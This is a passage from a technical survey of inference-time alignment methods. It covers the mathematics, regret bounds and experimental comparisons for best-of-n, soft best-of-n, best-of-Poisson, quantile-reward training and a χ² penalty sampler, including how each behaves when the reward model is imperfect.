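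The table compares these measures for the toy case and the earlier random-bit example. In that example, the base model writes random bits, here 100 of them, and each 1 multiplies the weight by e.

| Measure | Toy case | 100 random bits |
|---|---|---|
| exp(KL) | 1.70 | 66,000 |
| Average coverage | 2.64 | 2.5 × 10⁸ |
| Worst-case coverage | 5.86 | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| Token-level coverage | 7.34 | 1.46 |

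The first three rows always come in this order. Token-level coverage can be exponentially smaller than worst-case coverage. Suppose the base model generates a string of H fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and the reward accepts only the string of all ones. At each position, the probability of a 1 is 1 under π* and 1/2 under the base model, so token-level coverage is 2. Worst-case coverage is the ratio for the whole string, 2^H. With H = 40, rejection sampling on complete responses takes about 1.1 trillion attempts on average. With exact prefix values, a sampler can accept or reject each token separately, which takes an average of two attempts per token, or 80 in all.

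The toy case is a counterexample to Rohatgi and colleagues' claim that token-level coverage never exceeds worst-case coverage. Response 4 is one of two continuations of token A, and the other is poor. Once A is written, π* raises the probability of response 4 by a factor of 7.34. This is more than its overall factor of 5.86 because π* makes A less likely.

Coverage also limits what any method can achieve with an imperfect reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the reward model's mean squared error ε² on base-model responses, so large errors on responses that the base model rarely writes hardly affect it. For any method and any attainable coverage level C of at least 16, they construct a case in which the method's expected true reward is at least √(Cε²)/4 below that of a comparator policy with average coverage at most C. With C = 100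 and ε = 0.1, this regret is at least 0.25, however much computation the method uses.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n is a simpler approximation with a fixed budget. Draw n responses from the base model, then return one of them with probability proportional to exp(r/β). Ordinary best-of-n, by contrast, always returns the highest-scoring one. With n = 1, the soft version is the base model, and as n grows it converges to π*. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), by Verdun and colleagues, introduced the method and gives its output distribution π_n:

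π_n(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) × E[1/Ẑ_y]

Here Ẑ_y is the average weight in a sample of y and n − 1 random responses. A response with a very large weight raises its own denominator, so small samples underrepresent the best responses. In the toy case with n = 2, response 4 has probability 0.09, compared with 0.29 under π*.

Verdun and colleagues prove that

KL(π* ‖ π_n) ≤ log(1 + χ²(π* ‖ π_ref)/n)

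The bound on the divergence is at most χ²/n, where n is the number of samples and χ² is the average coverage minus one. For normal rewards, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 takes about 510 samples at β = 0.5 and 84 million at β = 0.25. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n. At β = 0.1, sinh²(1/(2β)) is about 5,500, so 55,000 samples are enough to guarantee the same divergence for any such reward.

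This divergence is in the opposite direction from the one in the regret on J, where the regret equals β KL(π_n ‖ π*), but it still bounds total variation distance by √(KL/2). For rewards between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues also show that the loss in expected reward relative to π* is at most a fraction K/(K + n) of the expected reward of π*, where K = exp(1/β)/Z − 1. If K is 99, for example, 900 samples limit the loss to about 10%.

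They also claim, incorrectly, that the 1/n rate for the KL divergence cannot be improved. For two equally likely responses with weights 1 and 2, the divergence is 0.057 for n = 1, 0.015 for n = 2 and 0.0035 for n = 4, so each doubling of n divides it by about four. This happens because the errors in the output probabilities shrink like 1/n, and KL divergence is proportional to the square of small errors. The upper bound is valid but loose for large n.

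*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* proves that the KL divergence of soft best-of-n from the base model never exceeds that of π*, KL(π* ‖ π_ref). The divergence of soft best-of-n is also at most log n minus the entropy of the normalized weights, averaged over repeated samples. This average is never more than log 2 above KL(π* ‖ π_ref), but it can be far below it. With 1,000 samples, the average cannot exceed log 1,000 ≈ 6.9, even if KL(π* ‖ π_ref) is 50.

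Long responses are the main difficulty. Verdun and colleagues study independent tokens with a reward that averages per-token scores. In this setting, tilting whole blocks and tilting each token separately lead to the same target if the temperatures match, but they need very different numbers of samples. If A is the average coverage for one token, a block of m tokens has average coverage A^m, and the bound becomes log(1 + (A^m − 1)/n). The theorem statement has (A − 1)^m in place of A^m − 1, which would wrongly imply that long blocks are easy to sample whenever A is below 2, but the proof has the correct expression.

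For the 100 random bits, A is 1.21. Choosing each bit from 1,000 candidates limits the total KL divergence to about 0.02 and uses 100,000 candidate tokens. For the same guarantee, soft best-of-n on complete responses needs about 12 billion responses of 100 tokens each. This reduction depends on scoring every candidate token and on the tokens being independent, which Verdun and colleagues acknowledge they are not in language models. When tokens depend on one another, scoring a candidate requires its prefix value V*.

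## Best-of-n sampling in place of the tilted distribution

Best-of-n sampling needs neither Z(x) nor a temperature. It simply returns the highest-scoring of n responses from the base model.

To find its output distribution, let F(y) be the probability that a base-model response scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n samples score no higher than y with probability F(y)ⁿ, and all score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. If no two responses have the same reward, the difference is the probability that y wins:

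π_BoN(y | x) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives this formula as a lemma. In the four-response example, F takes the values 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 and 1, so response 2 has probability 0.8⁴ − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.35 when n = 4.

| Response | Base model | Best-of-4 | Best-of-7 | Best-of-100 | Tilted, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
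| 1 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.29 |

At β = 1, best-of-n sampling achieves its highest KL-regularized objective J at n = 4, where J is 1.147, compared with a maximum of 1.232. The total variation distance between best-of-4 and π* is 0.19. Best-of-4 produces both the worst response (response 1) and the best (response 4) less often than π* does, and no choice of n corrects both errors. At n = 7, response 4 reaches its tilted probability, but response 1 has a probability below 1%. As n grows, the probability of response 4 approaches 1, whereas π* at a fixed β gives all four responses positive probability.

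### A tilt on ranks

Suppose that rewards have no ties and every single response is improbable, as is typical of long texts with a real-valued reward. Let u = F(y) be the percentile of a response's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Percentiles of base-model responses are then uniform, and the highest of n has density n uⁿ⁻¹. Hence

π_BoN(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp((n − 1) log u) / (1/n)

Best-of-n is therefore also a tilted distribution, with log u as its reward and 1/(n − 1) as its temperature. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) similarly describes it as a tilt on rank scores. The normalizing constant of this distribution is the average of uⁿ⁻¹ under the base model, which is 1/n for every prompt, so best-of-n in effect replaces the original reward with one whose constant is known in advance.

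Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking of the rewards, so it discards the size of the differences between them. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three responses, with base probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 has an expected reward of 0.24, while a tilted distribution with the same KL divergence from the base model reaches 0.32. Best-of-4 does worse because it gives half its probability to the second response, which is only slightly better than the first. The gap becomes negligible only around n = 50.

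### The KL divergence from the base model

The density of u also gives the KL divergence. The average of log u under best-of-n is −1/n, so

KL(π_BoN ‖ π_ref) = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers used it as if it were exact for any language model. In the toy case, the true divergence at n = 4 is 0.57, while the formula gives 0.64. The true divergence can never exceed −log 0.05 ≈ 3.0, but the formula grows without limit as n increases.

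The formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to contain repeats. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 100, the error is below 0.01 whenever δ is below 5 × 10⁻⁷. Long responses usually meet this condition, but short answers often don't.

The proof also assumes that all rewards differ. When ties are broken at random, the divergence depends on the probability of each reward level, not of each individual response. A yes/no checker has only two levels, so the formula can be far off even if every response is unique. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, two equally likely outcomes have rewards 0 and 1. The divergence stays below log 2 ≈ 0.69 for every n, but the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000. Plots that use the formula for the horizontal axis can therefore make best-of-n look less efficient than it is. Beirami and colleagues propose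 a closer estimate that uses the selected response's probability under the base model.

### When best-of-n matches the tilted distribution

Best-of-n equals π* exactly when uⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to exp(r/β). Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that, without ties, this requires a particular reward distribution under the base model:

P(reward ≤ t) = exp((t − b)/(β(n − 1))) for t ≤ b

Here b is the highest possible reward, and the shortfall from b follows an exponential distribution with mean β(n − 1). Few real reward models are likely to produce this distribution at any n.

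Best-of-n also matches the tilted distribution exactly when rewards are yes/no, a case the theorem excludes because such rewards have ties. Both best-of-n and exponential tilting preserve the base model's relative probabilities among correct answers and among wrong ones. They change only the total probability of a correct answer, so for every n > 1 some β gives the same distribution.

Normally distributed rewards give a typical example of the mismatch. If base-model rewards follow N(0, 1), best-of-100 has an average reward of 2.51 with a standard deviation of 0.43. The tilted distribution π* with the same KL divergence from the base model has an average of 2.69 and a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-100 achieves 93% of the gain in reward possible at that KL divergence, but its outputs are much more uniform in quality than those of π*, and its KL divergence from π* is 0.49. This mismatch matters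 little to a developer who only wants a high reward, but it does matter to one who needs samples from π*.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar give an asymptotic guarantee for long outputs, modeled as Markov chains of m tokens with additive rewards. If n grows as exp(mδ), where δ is the allowed KL divergence per token, the divergence between best-of-n and π*, divided by m, goes to zero as m increases. The total divergence can still grow with length, and the number of samples soon becomes impractical. At δ = 0.1, 100 tokens require about 22,000 samples and 1,000 tokens require e¹⁰⁰.

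### One number for compute and tilt

In best-of-n, the number of samples n also sets the strength of the tilt. Drawing more samples cannot bring the output closer to a fixed π*, because it changes the distribution that best-of-n samples from. Soft best-of-n avoids this by setting β separately from n.

The same n also corresponds to different temperatures on different prompts. For a yes/no reward and a prompt with success probability p, the matching temperature satisfies

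exp(1/β) = [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] / [p (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹]

| Base success rate | Success rate of best-of-4 | Matching β | KL from base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| 20% | 59% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 94% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 99.99% | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The easiest prompt gets the strongest tilt, although it has the least to gain.

With real-valued rewards and no ties, best-of-n for a given n has the same KL divergence from the base model on every prompt, however much the rewards vary. But with tilting at a fixed β, the divergence of π* from the base model is σ²/(2β²) for normal rewards with standard deviation σ, so a prompt with σ = 0.1 gets a hundredth of the divergence of one with σ = 1. If the responses to a prompt are about equally good, best-of-n still moves just as far from the base model, and most of what it selects for may be noise in the reward model. *Best-of-Tails* (2026)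 addresses the variation between prompts by estimating how heavy the upper tail of each prompt's rewards is and adjusting the selection rule accordingly.

### An imperfect reward model

So far, the reward has been taken at face value. Huang and colleagues distinguish the true reward r_true from the reward model r that the sampler uses. They compare best-of-n with a comparator policy π_c, which can be any distribution with a high true reward:

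regret = E_{π_c}[r_true(x, y)] − E_{π_BoN}[r_true(x, y)]

This regret differs from the regret on J and from the distance to π*. It includes no KL penalty, so a sampler that always returns one excellent answer can have zero regret while being far from π*. Even an exact sample from π* can have high regret if the reward model is wrong.

Suppose that one response in 10,000 is bad, with a true reward of 0 but an estimated reward of 1, and that all others have a true and estimated reward of 0.9. The reward model's root-mean-square error on base responses is then ε = 0.01. Best-of-100 returns a bad response 1% of the time, but best-of-10,000 does so 63% of the time. Exact sampling from π* at β = 0.01 does so 69% of the time.

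The lower bound of the previous section, √(Cε²)/4 for a comparator with average coverage C, limits every method. For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound with two terms. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max and n is large enough relative to C, then up to a constant factor

regret ≤ R_max C log(R_max/ε)/n + √(nε²)

The first term covers the risk that the sample contains nothing as good as a typical response from the comparator, and it shrinks as n grows. The second covers the loss from errors in the reward model. Best-of-n never makes a response more than n times as likely as the base model does, so its average coverage is at most n. The average error on the selected responses is therefore at most √(nε²), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

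The best n balances the two terms and is proportional to (R_max C log(R_max/ε)/ε)^(2/3), which gives a regret proportional to (R_max C ε² log(R_max/ε))^(1/3). If we ignore constants and logarithms and set R_max = 1, C = 25 and ε = 0.01, the sum of the two terms is smallest near n = 290, where it is 0.26. At n = 10,000 the second term alone equals 1, the full range of the reward. For comparison, √(Cε²) is 0.05.

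These weaknesses come from best-of-n itself, not from the proof. For any sufficiently large n, Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the regret of best-of-n is at least √(nε²), up to logarithmic factors, even though the comparator's coverage is small. They also show that for every n there is a problem with regret of order ε^(2/3), so tuning n cannot achieve the rate of the general lower bound, which is proportional to ε. Their pessimistic sampler achieves that rate by replacing the KL penalty with a χ² penalty.

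Best-of-n does better when the comparator's worst-case coverage C_∞ is small. The first term of the bound becomes R_max exp(−n/C_∞), so n only needs to be about C_∞ log(R_max/ε). The regret is then proportional to √(C_∞ ε² log(R_max/ε)), which matches the lower bound's dependence on ε up to the logarithm. This case is relevant to tasks with right and wrong answers, where average and worst-case coverage are equal if the comparator is the base model conditioned on a correct answer.

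In experiments with Phi-3-Mini, the effect of a large n depended strongly on the reward model. On the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model when the reward model had 1.4 billion parameters, but raised it by 13.1% when the reward model had 7 billion.

### Win rate instead of expected reward

Whether best-of-n is suboptimal depends on how quality is measured. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, replace expected true reward with the win rate, the probability that a response beats a random base-model response, counting ties as half. They argue that developers usually train and evaluate reward models on pairwise comparisons, so the numerical value of the true reward may have no clear meaning. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant also changes the mean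 squared error but not the response that best-of-n selects.

Their measure of error, ε_p, is the average disagreement between the reward model and the true reward on pairs of base-model responses. Up to a constant factor, the win-rate regret is at most

n ε_p log(1/ε_p) + Σ_y max(0, π_c(y | x) − M π_ref(y | x)), with M = n/log(1/ε_p)

The sum is the part of the comparator's probability that exceeds M times the base model's. Sriraman and Block also prove a lower bound for all methods that sample from the base model and score the samples. A tuned best-of-n matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor.

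The two analyses are compatible because Huang and colleagues' difficult cases involve rare responses that greatly affect the expected reward but barely change the win rate. Win rate also counts a slightly worse answer and a dangerous one as the same loss, so a method with an optimal win rate may still have rare, severe failures. Too large an n is harmful under either measure. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block suggest picking a response at random from the top 1/M of the sample, which keeps the strength of selection fixed as n grows.

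### How true reward changes with n

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) study the point at which the true reward begins to fall while the reward model's score still rises. They claim that for any bounded true reward, its expected value under best-of-n is either monotone in n or has a single turning point. This claim is too strong. Suppose the true reward is 0.5 for responses that the reward model ranks below the median, 1 from there to the 90th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.9th, and 1 above that. Its expected value is 0.65 at n = 1, 0.69 at n = 2, 0.07 at n = 30 and 0.99 at n = 5,000, so it has two turning points.

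*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao et al., 2026) proves a weaker version that covers this case. Let Q(u) be the average true reward at percentile u of the reward model's score. The expected true reward under best-of-n is the integral of Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹, and as n varies it cannot have more turning points than Q. A single peak therefore requires an assumption about Q. For large n, mostly the top of the curve matters. At n = 64, about half of the selected responses come from above the 99th percentile.

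Gui and colleagues also relate the shape of Q to the reward model's errors, assuming that the score is a bounded true reward plus independent noise. As n grows, the true reward keeps rising toward its maximum if the noise is normal, but levels off if it is Laplace, which has heavier tails. With still heavier tails, such as those of Student's t, the true reward eventually falls back to the base model's average, because an extreme score is then almost entirely noise. If the noise is larger for bad responses, even normal noise can make best-of-n worse than random selection.

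In their tests on public data, with 32 responses per prompt, such failures were rare and all occurred in code generation. In a separate test on the MATH-500 problems, when one reward model was given the answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was six percentage points lower at n = 256. A decline is therefore a real risk but not inevitable, and a curve that rises up to n = 32 may still fall at larger n.

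### Choosing n

HedgeTune, the method of Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the n at which the derivative of the expected true reward is zero:

∫ r_true(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

Choosing n this way requires a set of responses with both true and estimated rewards, for example from a stronger but more expensive judge. In the paper's toy example, the true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1, and the equation gives n = √156 ≈ 12.5. The expected true reward is 0.19 at n = 1, peaks at 0.68 for n = 12 and 13, and falls to 0.27 at n = 100. If the true reward has several peaks, a solution of the equation may be only a local maximum or a minimum, so it is safer to compare the expected true reward across the whole range of n.

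To test the effect of errors at the top of the scale, Khalaf and colleagues also generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and reversed the ranking among the top 5%. For n above about 50, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature scored about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n.

### Best-of-Poisson

Best-of-Poisson makes the number of samples random. It draws a number k from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, then runs best-of-n with n = k + 1, so it uses μ + 1 samples on average. If the reward is uniform between 0 and 1, the selected reward is at most u with probability u exp(−μ(1 − u)), which gives the density

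(1 + μu) exp(μ(u − 1))

For uniform rewards, the tilted distribution π* has a density proportional to exp(u/β), so it differs from Best-of-Poisson mainly by a linear factor. Khalaf and colleagues matched the expected rewards of the two distributions and found that their KL divergences from the base model differed by at most 0.007. Because the expected rewards are equal, this difference is also the KL divergence from Best-of-Poisson to π*, so the total variation distance between them is at most 0.06.

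Ordinary best-of-n is already close to the tilted distribution in this setting, with a corresponding divergence of 0.023 at n = 3 and 0.005 at n = 10. The main practical advantage of Best-of-Poisson is that μ can take any positive value, which allows finer control of the tilt than a whole number of samples.

Khalaf and colleagues argue that assuming uniform rewards loses little generality, since any reward r can be converted to its percentile u. But the conversion changes the target from exp(r/β) to exp(u/β). For normal rewards at β = 0.25, π* puts half its probability on a set of responses that together make up about 1 in 31,600 of the base model's draws. Best-of-Poisson makes a response at most μ + 1 times as likely as the base model does, so giving that set half the probability would take at least 15,800 samples on average.

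## Rewards and penalties that make the constant easy to estimate

Best-of-n does not need to estimate Z(x) because it uses only the percentile u of each reward, and the percentiles of base-model responses have a known distribution. Two methods from 2025 change the target distribution to make its normalizing constant easier to find. Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), a training method by Matrenok and colleagues, keeps the KL penalty but uses u as the reward, which gives every prompt the same known constant. InferenceTimePessimism, a sampler by Huang and colleagues, keeps the original reward but replaces the KL penalty with a χ² penalty, whose normalizer takes far fewer samples to estimate.

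### Quantile rewards

The quantile reward is this percentile, the share of base-model responses that score no higher. Without ties it is uniform between 0 and 1, so

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

At β = 0.1 this is about 2,203 for every prompt and every reward function.

The quantile target is much closer to the base model than π* usually is at the same β. It multiplies a response's probability by at most exp(1/β)/Z, which is almost exactly 1/β, so at β = 0.1 no response becomes more than about ten times as likely. If the original rewards follow N(0, 1), π* raises the average reward by 10 at this β, while the quantile target can raise it by at most 1.76, the average reward of the top tenth of responses. Matrenok and colleagues interpret the quantile target as an approximation to best-of-n with n = 1/β + 1. At β = 0.1, its KL divergence from best-of-11 is only about 0.035.

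Using any increasing function f of the quantile as the reward also gives a computable constant, ∫₀¹ exp(f(u)/β) du, as long as the integral is finite. If f(u) = log u, the constant is β/(β + 1), which equals the 1/n of best-of-n when n = 1 + 1/β. If f is the inverse of the normal distribution function, the constant is exp(1/(2β²)), and the target is π* itself if the original rewards were N(0, 1). But at β = 0.1, that target consists of responses whose rewards are about ten standard deviations above the mean. No feasible sample could measure their quantiles, so f(u) is unknown for these responses even though the constant is known.

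### Estimating the quantiles

QRPO estimates the quantile u of each training response's reward before training. For each prompt, it draws n responses from the base model, scores them, and computes the share û that score no higher than the training response. This estimate is unbiased, with standard deviation √(u(1 − u)/n). For a response at the 90th percentile, the standard deviation is 0.30 with one sample, 0.17 with three and 0.07 with twenty.

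Matrenok and colleagues compare this noise with the standard deviation of β log Ẑ, but for N(0, 1) rewards, the formula they use holds only when n is far above exp(1/β²). In small samples, bias is the worse problem. With ten such rewards at β = 0.1, β log Ẑ averages about 1.3, while the true value, β log Z, is 5.

The constant is exact only when the quantiles are exact. With a single reference sample, the estimated quantile û is always 0 or 1. If that sample is the median response, the correct constant at β = 0.1 is (1 + e¹⁰)/2 ≈ 11,014, five times the value that QRPO uses. Ties also make the formula inaccurate. In the toy case with four responses, the quantiles are 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 and 1, and the true constant is about 4,074. For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues recommend estimating the probability of each value and computing the sum directly.

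The method has a more serious problem with yes/no rewards, because it barely raises the success rate on prompts the base model rarely solves. If the base model solves a prompt 1% of the time, wrong answers have quantile 0.99 and correct ones have quantile 1. At β = 0.1, the target raises the success rate only to 1.1%, whereas it raises a base success rate of 50% to 99.3%. With continuous rewards, the method has the same drawbacks as best-of-n, since it ignores the size of reward differences and moves equally far from the base model on every prompt.

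### Training on single responses

Taking logarithms in the formula for the target gives β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) = u − β log Z. QRPO trains a model π_θ to satisfy this equation by minimizing the average of

[û − β log Z − β log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))]²

Because Z(x) is known, the loss can be computed for each response separately, whereas many related losses compare two responses to cancel Z(x). The responses can come from any source, including an existing dataset.

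The term β log Z acts as a threshold. At β = 0.1 it is 0.77, so training starts by raising the probability of responses above the 77th percentile and lowering that of the rest. In one preference dataset, the preferred responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. The loss trains the model to make a response at 0.91 about four times as likely and one at 0.45 about 1/25 as likely. In training at β = 0.1, preferred responses did become more likely and rejected ones less likely. At β = 0.01 and below, the threshold is at least 0.95, and both kinds became less likely.

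Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), with REBEL, which fits differences between rewards, and with SimPO, a preference method that corrects for length. They trained 225 models per method, starting from Llama 8B Tülu 3 SFT or Mistral 7B Instruct. The table shows length-corrected win rates, in percent, on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with an AI judge.

| Model and training data | QRPO | DPO | SimPO | REBEL |
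|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 50.6 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 49.8 | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 44.4 | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 |

QRPO has a clear lead on Llama with UltraFeedback and a small lead or none elsewhere. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of test cases passed, QRPO raised Llama's average from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO, 26.1% for REBEL and 22.3% for SimPO. QRPO's lead over DPO is modest given their margins of error of 1.0 and 1.4 points.

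These scores are weak evidence that the trained models match the quantile target. The best chat results came at β = 0.0003, where the exact target favors roughly the top 3 in 10,000 base-model responses. The chat experiments used only one or three reference samples per prompt, far too few to identify such responses. When a training response scores below all of its reference samples, û = 0 and the target log-ratio in the loss is about −3,300. The loss evidently gives a useful training signal even with such crude targets. Matrenok and colleagues also saw quick early gains at small β followed by sharp declines, and they advise against small β for training on many tasks at once.

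More reference samples steadily improved the results when the training responses came from the base model. When the training responses came from a stronger model, one or three reference samples were nearly enough, because most of those responses scored higher than the base model's.

For the same reason, quantiles become less informative once the trained model is much better than the base model. Matrenok and colleagues suggest training in rounds, with the latest model as the new base. They show that, for a fixed reward, N rounds at temperature β have the same optimum as one round at β/N. But recomputing the quantiles in each round changes the reward, and two rounds at β = 0.1 can then make the best response 100 times as likely, compared with 20 times for one round at β = 0.05.

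### A χ² penalty

Huang and colleagues change the penalty instead. In the notation used here, their objective is

E_π[r(x, y)] − (β/2) χ²(π ‖ π_ref)

With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint that probabilities sum to 1, setting the derivative to zero gives r(x, y) − β π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) − λ = 0 wherever π is positive. The maximizer is

π_χ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × max(0, (r(x, y) − λ(x))/β)

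The weight is now linear in the reward above λ(x), and responses with rewards below λ(x) get probability zero. The normalizer λ(x) is a threshold subtracted from the reward instead of a sum that divides the weight. It is chosen so that the average weight under the base model is 1.

Sorting the rewards is enough to find λ. In the toy case at β = 0.5, if all four responses had positive weight, λ would be 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, where 0.75 is the average reward. That is above the lowest reward, 0, so response 1 gets zero weight. The other three have total base probability 0.5 and still contribute 0.75 to the average reward, so λ becomes (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.5. This is below their lowest reward, 1, so all three have positive weight and the search ends. Their weights are 1, 3 and 5, and their probabilities are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. With a KL penalty at the same β, response 4 would have probability 0.65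 instead of 0.25.

For real text, InferenceTimePessimism applies this procedure to a sample. Rewards lie between 0 and R_max.

1. Draw n base-model responses, sort their rewards and find the λ̂ that makes their average weight 1. This takes time proportional to n log n.
2. Set M = (R_max − λ̂)/β, the largest possible weight.
3. Draw up to n new responses, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by M. Return the first one accepted.
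4. If none is accepted, return one more base-model response.

An error in Ẑ cancels, but an error in λ̂ changes the relative probabilities of the accepted responses. The effect is only a change of temperature. If the true average weight at λ̂ is α instead of 1, the accepted responses follow exactly the χ² target for temperature αβ. Huang and colleagues' guarantee requires only that α be between 1/2 and 3/2.

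### Why it needs fewer samples

Since λ̂ is never below −β, the largest ratio to the base model, M, is at most R_max/β + 1. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, M is at most 21, so each accepted response takes at most 21 draws on average. Under a KL penalty with the same values, the ratio can be as high as exp(R_max/β), or about 485 million.

The second figure is a worst case that occurs only when nearly all base-model responses have reward 0. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the ratio is 20 under the KL penalty, as with quantile rewards, and 6.3 under the χ² penalty. In the worst case, the reduction comes from putting little probability on rare high-reward responses. If a single secret string among 2⁴⁰ has reward 1 and the rest have 0, the χ² target makes it at most 21 times as likely as the base model does, so a sampler can match the target closely while almost never producing the string.

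### The regret guarantee

This caution is useful when the reward model makes mistakes. Regret is again the shortfall in expected true reward from a comparator with average coverage C, and ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error. For an exact sample from π_χ, the argument has three steps:

- The reward model underestimates the comparator by at most √(Cε²) on average.
- Because π_χ maximizes the χ² objective, its estimated reward is at most (β/2)(C − C_χ) below the comparator's, where C_χ is the average coverage of π_χ.
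- The reward model overestimates π_χ by at most √(C_χ ε²), which is at most (β/2)C_χ + ε²/(2β).

The terms in C_χ cancel, leaving

regret ≤ √(Cε²) + βC/2 + ε²/(2β)

A KL penalty does not produce this cancellation, and Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that in some problems no β gives the KL target a comparable guarantee. With the χ² penalty, setting β = ε/√C bounds the regret by 2√(Cε²), which is within a constant factor of their lower bound for all methods. For C = 25 and ε = 0.01, β is 0.002 and the regret is at most 0.10.

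Estimating λ and limiting the number of draws change only the constants, provided that n is of order R_max/β up to a logarithm. In this example R_max/β is 500, but the constants in the proof would require about 360,000 samples. Some dependence on ε is unavoidable, because for any method that uses fewer than about 1/ε samples, Huang and colleagues construct a problem where the regret is of order 1/n.

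β alone sets the strength of selection, so performance does not collapse as n grows. More samples bring the output closer to π_χ, whereas in best-of-n they strengthen the tilt. In the earlier example with one bad but overrated response in 10,000, best-of-10,000 returned a bad response 63% of the time and exact KL tilting at β = 0.01 returned one 69% of the time. The χ² target at the same β returns one only 0.11% of the time, but it would return that response just as rarely if it were truly excellent.

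Huang and colleagues call the method "scaling-monotonic", but the guarantee is only a lower bound on performance. If a small sample happens to do better than the bound, performance can still fall toward it as n grows.

### Comparison with best-of-n

In the experiments, both methods had up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The table shows the relative change in accuracy over the base model, in percent, with a weak reward model (1.4 billion parameters) and a strong one (8 billion).

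| Base model and task | χ², weak | Best-of-n, weak | χ², strong | Best-of-n, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | +0.9 | −5.6 | +12.4 | +13.1 |
| Phi-3-Mini, MMLU | −0.7 | −5.6 | +21.1 | +16.2 |
| Phi-3-Mini, MATH | +3.4 | +3.3 | +26.7 | +21.7 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | +4.2 | −12.1 | +53.2 | +63.7 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | +10.3 | −20.1 | +91.4 | +102.1 |

The χ² sampler prevents most of the losses from a weak reward model, but with Mistral-7B and a strong reward model it scores about ten points below best-of-n. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favors the χ² sampler, because Huang and colleagues picked the best β for it but fixed n for best-of-n. When they tuned n as well, the two methods performed similarly. They attribute this to the yes/no true rewards in these tasks, for which their theory predicts that a tuned best-of-n is close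 to optimal. For one GSM8K prompt they examined, the strong reward model scored the best correct answers above every wrong one, so the χ² sampler's caution had no benefit.

β still needs tuning, and its meaning depends on the scale of the reward. Dividing every score by 1,000 without changing β brings the χ² target close to the base model, though the ranking of responses is the same. Sriraman and Block prove that, measured by win rate, the χ² sampler can be arbitrarily worse than their own rule of choosing at random from the top 1/M of the sample.

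*Best-of-Tails* treats the exponential and linear weights as members of one family, [1 + (α − 1)z]^(1/(α−1)), where z is a rescaled reward. The weight approaches exp(z) as α goes to 1 and is linear at α = 2. The method sets α for each prompt, with weights closer to exponential when high scores are rare and closer to linear when many responses score near the maximum.

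## Learned value heads and how their errors accumulate

Quantile rewards and the χ² penalty make the constant manageable by changing the target. A sampler that keeps π* as its target and generates text token by token needs the prefix value V*, which it can only estimate for real text. The estimate usually comes from a value head V̂, which maps a language model's internal representation of a prefix to a single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard design as one linear layer, or sometimes a small network, trained with squared error.

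### Regression on the final weight

Training a value head for π* takes three steps.

1. Draw responses from the base model.
2. Compute the final weight exp(r/β) of each one.
3. For every prefix of every response, adjust V̂ to reduce the squared difference between V̂(prefix) and that weight.

The average squared error is smallest when V̂ equals the mean weight of the continuations, which is V*. For token A in the toy case, V* is the 2.74 given earlier, although every training target is either 1 or 20.09.

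This regression is noisy when β is small. With a reward of 0 or 1 and β = 0.1, every training target is either 1 or 22,026, so a few successes dominate the loss on a hard prompt.

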